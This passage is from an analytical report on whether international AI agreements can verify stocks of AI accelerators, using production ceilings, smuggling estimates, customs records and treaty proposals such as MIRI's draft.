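where $B_t$ is the production ceiling in year $t$ and $P_t$ is declared production. If unused memory from one year counts again towards the next year's ceiling, the sum will be too high.

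Retirements add another error, though a smaller one while most accelerators are new. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, mostly from A100s. At $10,000 to $15,000 each, that is 750,000 to 1.1 million A100s, or about 240,000 to 360,000 H100e. By the end of 2025 these chips were about three to four years old, so an outsider couldn't tell how many were still running, and that uncertainty alone is larger than the Colossus cluster.

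### How large would a secret stock have to be?

The designers that Epoch AI tracks sold over 10 million H100e in 2025, so a 5% error in estimating their output would be about 500,000 H100e. That is two and a half times the 200,000 GPUs that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists for Colossus in March 2025. It is also about three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

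The public estimates aren't accurate to within 5%. Measured in packages, Epoch AI's total for Nvidia through October 2025 was within 2% of Nvidia's own, but only because its errors for Hopper and Blackwell mostly cancelled. They cancel much less when measured in computing power, since a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI's total is then about 10.7 million H100e and Nvidia's is 11.5 million, a difference of 7%. For Blackwell alone, the error was 15%.

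To see what errors of this size mean for detection, suppose the error in the balance is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and inspectors investigate any gap above $1.645\sigma$. They will then raise a false alarm 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of noticing a real loss, the loss must be another $1.645\sigma$ above the threshold:

$$\text{smallest reliably detectable loss} = 3.29\,\sigma$$

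The table applies this to 10 million H100e of production and assumes that every other entry is exact.

| Standard deviation of production | In H100e | Smallest reliably detectable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 61,000 | 200,000 H100e |
| 2% | 200,000 | 660,000 H100e |
| 5% | 500,000 | 1.6 million H100e |
| 7% | 700,000 | 2.3 million H100e |
| 15% | 1.5 million | 4.9 million H100e |

To detect that one Colossus's worth of chips was missing, inspectors would need a production figure with an error of about 0.6%. If production were 25 million H100e a year, the error could be no more than 0.24%. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a smaller hidden cluster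 would be enough to train such a model each year, so inspectors would have to detect smaller losses. Partly for that reason, the draft would restrict the research behind this trend.

### Replacing, testing or capping a declaration

An outside estimate could replace a maker's declaration, test whether it is plausible, or cap what the maker could have produced in secret.

The earlier evidence doesn't support replacing declarations with outside estimates. An error of 7% is more than ten times too large to detect a missing cluster the size of Colossus, and that error is for Nvidia, which is easier to estimate because it publishes detailed revenue and has disclosed unit totals. Epoch AI's first estimate for Trainium2 was almost 80% too high. If outside estimates became the official production entry, inspectors would spend most of their time investigating discrepancies caused by errors in the estimates.

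Testing a declaration against revenue works better, as long as the lie is large. Epoch AI's count of 2.54 million Blackwells at about $37,000 each implies $94 billion of revenue. If Nvidia had declared 1.5 million, the implied average price would have been $63,000, far above reported prices, which would give inspectors good reason to question the declaration. But if Nvidia had made 3 million and declared 2.7 million, the implied price would have been a believable $35,000. The 300,000 undeclared packages would provide 750,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate.

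Revenue is useful for this test because a ceiling can only reject declarations that are too high. Overstating production could still matter, for instance if a country wanted to pass off smuggled accelerators as its own. To catch an understatement from the input side, inspectors need to know how much memory and packaging the maker received and didn't use.

The earlier evidence supports only a loose cap on secret production. Even given Nvidia's forecast share of packaging capacity, the central bound of 4.7 million Blackwells allows 1.7 million hidden packages, or more than 4 million H100e. The memory left over in 2025 gives a similar worldwide limit of up to 1.6 million B300s. A cap of 4 million H100e rules out a secret programme of 10 million H100e but allows 20 computers the size of Colossus.

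Caps on hidden production can be tighter in absolute terms where output is smaller. Huawei's known HBM stockpile was enough for about 2 million dies in finished packages in 2025. If Huawei had declared the highest published estimate of its output, 1.46 million dies, it could have hidden up to about 540,000 more, or 220,000 H100e. If it had declared only 300,000 910Cs, it could have hidden up to 570,000 H100e. Both caps would be too low if there were undiscovered stockpiles. Inspectors would also need to know about new designs, because half of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 don't use HBM.

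### Declared, shipped and then diverted

Production bounds don't help if the maker declares an accelerator honestly and someone diverts it later. In late 2025, the Taiwanese server company Gigabyte shipped a rack with 72 Blackwell packages to a customer in Malaysia, with the required export permits and an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The rack later turned up in a Shanghai data centre, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), and Gigabyte used the rack's serial numbers to identify the original buyer. Any correct production ceiling would already have included those 72 packages, and the false entries in a chip balance would have been Malaysia's exports and China's imports.

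The table compares this kind of cheating with others.

| What the cheater does | Does the balance show a gap? | Does a production ceiling help? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes accelerators off the books and hides them | No | Only if total output exceeds the ceiling |
| Moves declared accelerators to a hidden site | Yes, if inspectors count the stock they left | No |
| Reports working accelerators as scrapped | No | No |
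| Hides accelerators before the first count | No | Only as a cap on past production |

Epoch AI estimates smuggling to China from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it adds up allegations in indictments and press reports, which come to about 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of this comes from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and another in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scales it up to allow for undetected smuggling.

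The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its 90% interval runs from 10% to 80% in one part of the report and from 10% to 60% in another. Before any other adjustment, 282,000 H100e would imply a total of 2.8 million at a 10% detection rate and about 350,000 at 80%. The median estimate with this approach is 530,000.

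At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers that journalists have found by the amount each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, with annual volumes of about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000 H100e, and averaging the simulated results from both ends gives the headline figure of 660,000.

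ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100e. About half of the difference comes from counting fewer chips, and the rest from assuming less powerful ones, with a larger share of A100s in 2024 and a smaller share of Blackwells in 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because they aren't fully independent. ChinaTalk and, for the Chinese end, Epoch AI both built on an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

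### Customs records

Every legal shipment should leave two customs records, one in the exporting country and one in the importing country. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an explorer that combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. It places 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, uses the same data to report a US share of 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number, so a customs balance needs to be labeled as counting either chips or computing power.

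Smuggling can also show up as a mismatch between the exporting and importing countries' records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling would explain why the importing country's figure is higher, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so the importer has less reason to lie than the exporter. The gap may also have innocent explanations. For example, Malaysia may not have counted goods that passed through a free-trade zone as its own exports.

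Converting the $3.2 billion difference into accelerators requires assuming a price. At about $35,000 per GPU, typical for H100 servers, the difference would represent around 91,000 H100e. If the servers were Blackwell racks at $44,000 to $49,000 per package, it would represent 160,000 to 180,000 H100e. So one pair of countries could account for a substantial part of the smuggling estimate, but the same dollar figure could represent up to twice as much computing power depending on the product.

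Customs categories are also too broad to count accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million two years earlier. AI servers probably explain most of an increase that large, but the category includes other computers. Chip categories also miss chips that cross a border inside other products. American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) puts US net imports of these chips at about $50 billion.

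Smugglers can also lie on the form. In October 2026, Malaysian officials intercepted 30 AI servers, worth $12.2 million, that the shippers had declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). If the importer repeated the lie, servers like these would be missing from the server category in both countries. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade and government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true number, because it could count only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

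Customs records are a useful second source because they don't depend on yields or packaging capacity. They can reveal a suspicious route, as they did with Malaysia, but they can't establish the balance's trade entry to within 1%.

### What treaty proposals ask for

The detailed proposals for an AI agreement don't rely on outside estimates of production. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put monitors in the supply chain. They would follow the fabrication of logic chips and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly, and track each new accelerator until it is installed at a declared site. Factories that couldn't be monitored this way would have to stop making AI chips. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

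Its other provisions match the entries of a chip balance closely:

- Within 120 days, each country would declare every cluster larger than 16 H100e, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.
- Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a technical body would have to approve each transfer.
- Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

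The last rule would prevent a country from hiding accelerators as scrap. Production bounds are far less precise than the treaty's 16 H100e threshold requires, since a 5% error in estimated 2025 output equals about 31,000 clusters of 16 H100e. A cluster also exceeds the threshold if it has more memory than 16 H100s, so five B300s would qualify even though they provide only about 12.5 H100e.

Scher and Thiergart propose two ways to find accelerators. Countries could declare their existing stock and let inspectors check it, or inspectors could monitor the factories and record accelerators as they are made. A chain of custody would then have to track each one, using security cameras at data centres or chips that report their own location. Cameras and site visits could start immediately. Location reporting would need more secure chips, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake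 its position. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because one large training run can be split across several small sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one needn't defeat the others. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The technical layers work only on accelerators that inspectors can reach. Whistleblowers could also report hidden accelerators, so they complement production bounds better.

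### Can concentrated supply make counting feasible?

The argument for counting accelerators at the source is that few companies make them and their main parts. Monitors at a few dozen plants could see most new accelerators before they reach thousands of buyers. A secret competitor would also take a long time to establish. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) points out that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, even with the strong demand of 2026.

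The most serious objection concerns the existing stock of chips. Scher and colleagues reject the idea that new chips will soon make old ones irrelevant, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 22 million H100e existed at the end of 2025 and production grew 2.5-fold a year from 10 million in 2025, the old stock would fall to about a fifth of the total after two years, but hiding 1% of it would still leave 220,000 H100e outside the agreement. They think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100e or more, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

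New factories would weaken the case more slowly. Huawei is building its own plants, and Intel and several packaging companies are becoming alternatives to TSMC, so a list of monitored sites would need regular updates. To limit new factories, MIRI's draft would require the United States and China to agree on every transfer of chip-making equipment, but this would do little about equipment a country already has or can make itself.

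Both proposals depend on cooperation that doesn't exist yet. Much of the supply chain is in Taiwan, whose political status makes it hard to include as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, which it accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Outside analysts, by contrast, can calculate production bounds before any government agrees to cooperate.

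Partial cooperation would improve the bounds, though perhaps less than one might hope. Suppose the three memory makers told inspectors exactly how many HBM stacks each customer received, and the customers had no other stock. If packaging yield could be anywhere from 90 to 95%, the same stacks could still be enough for anywhere from 10 million to almost 10.6 million H100e. To close that gap, inspectors would have to go into the packaging plants and count the failures.
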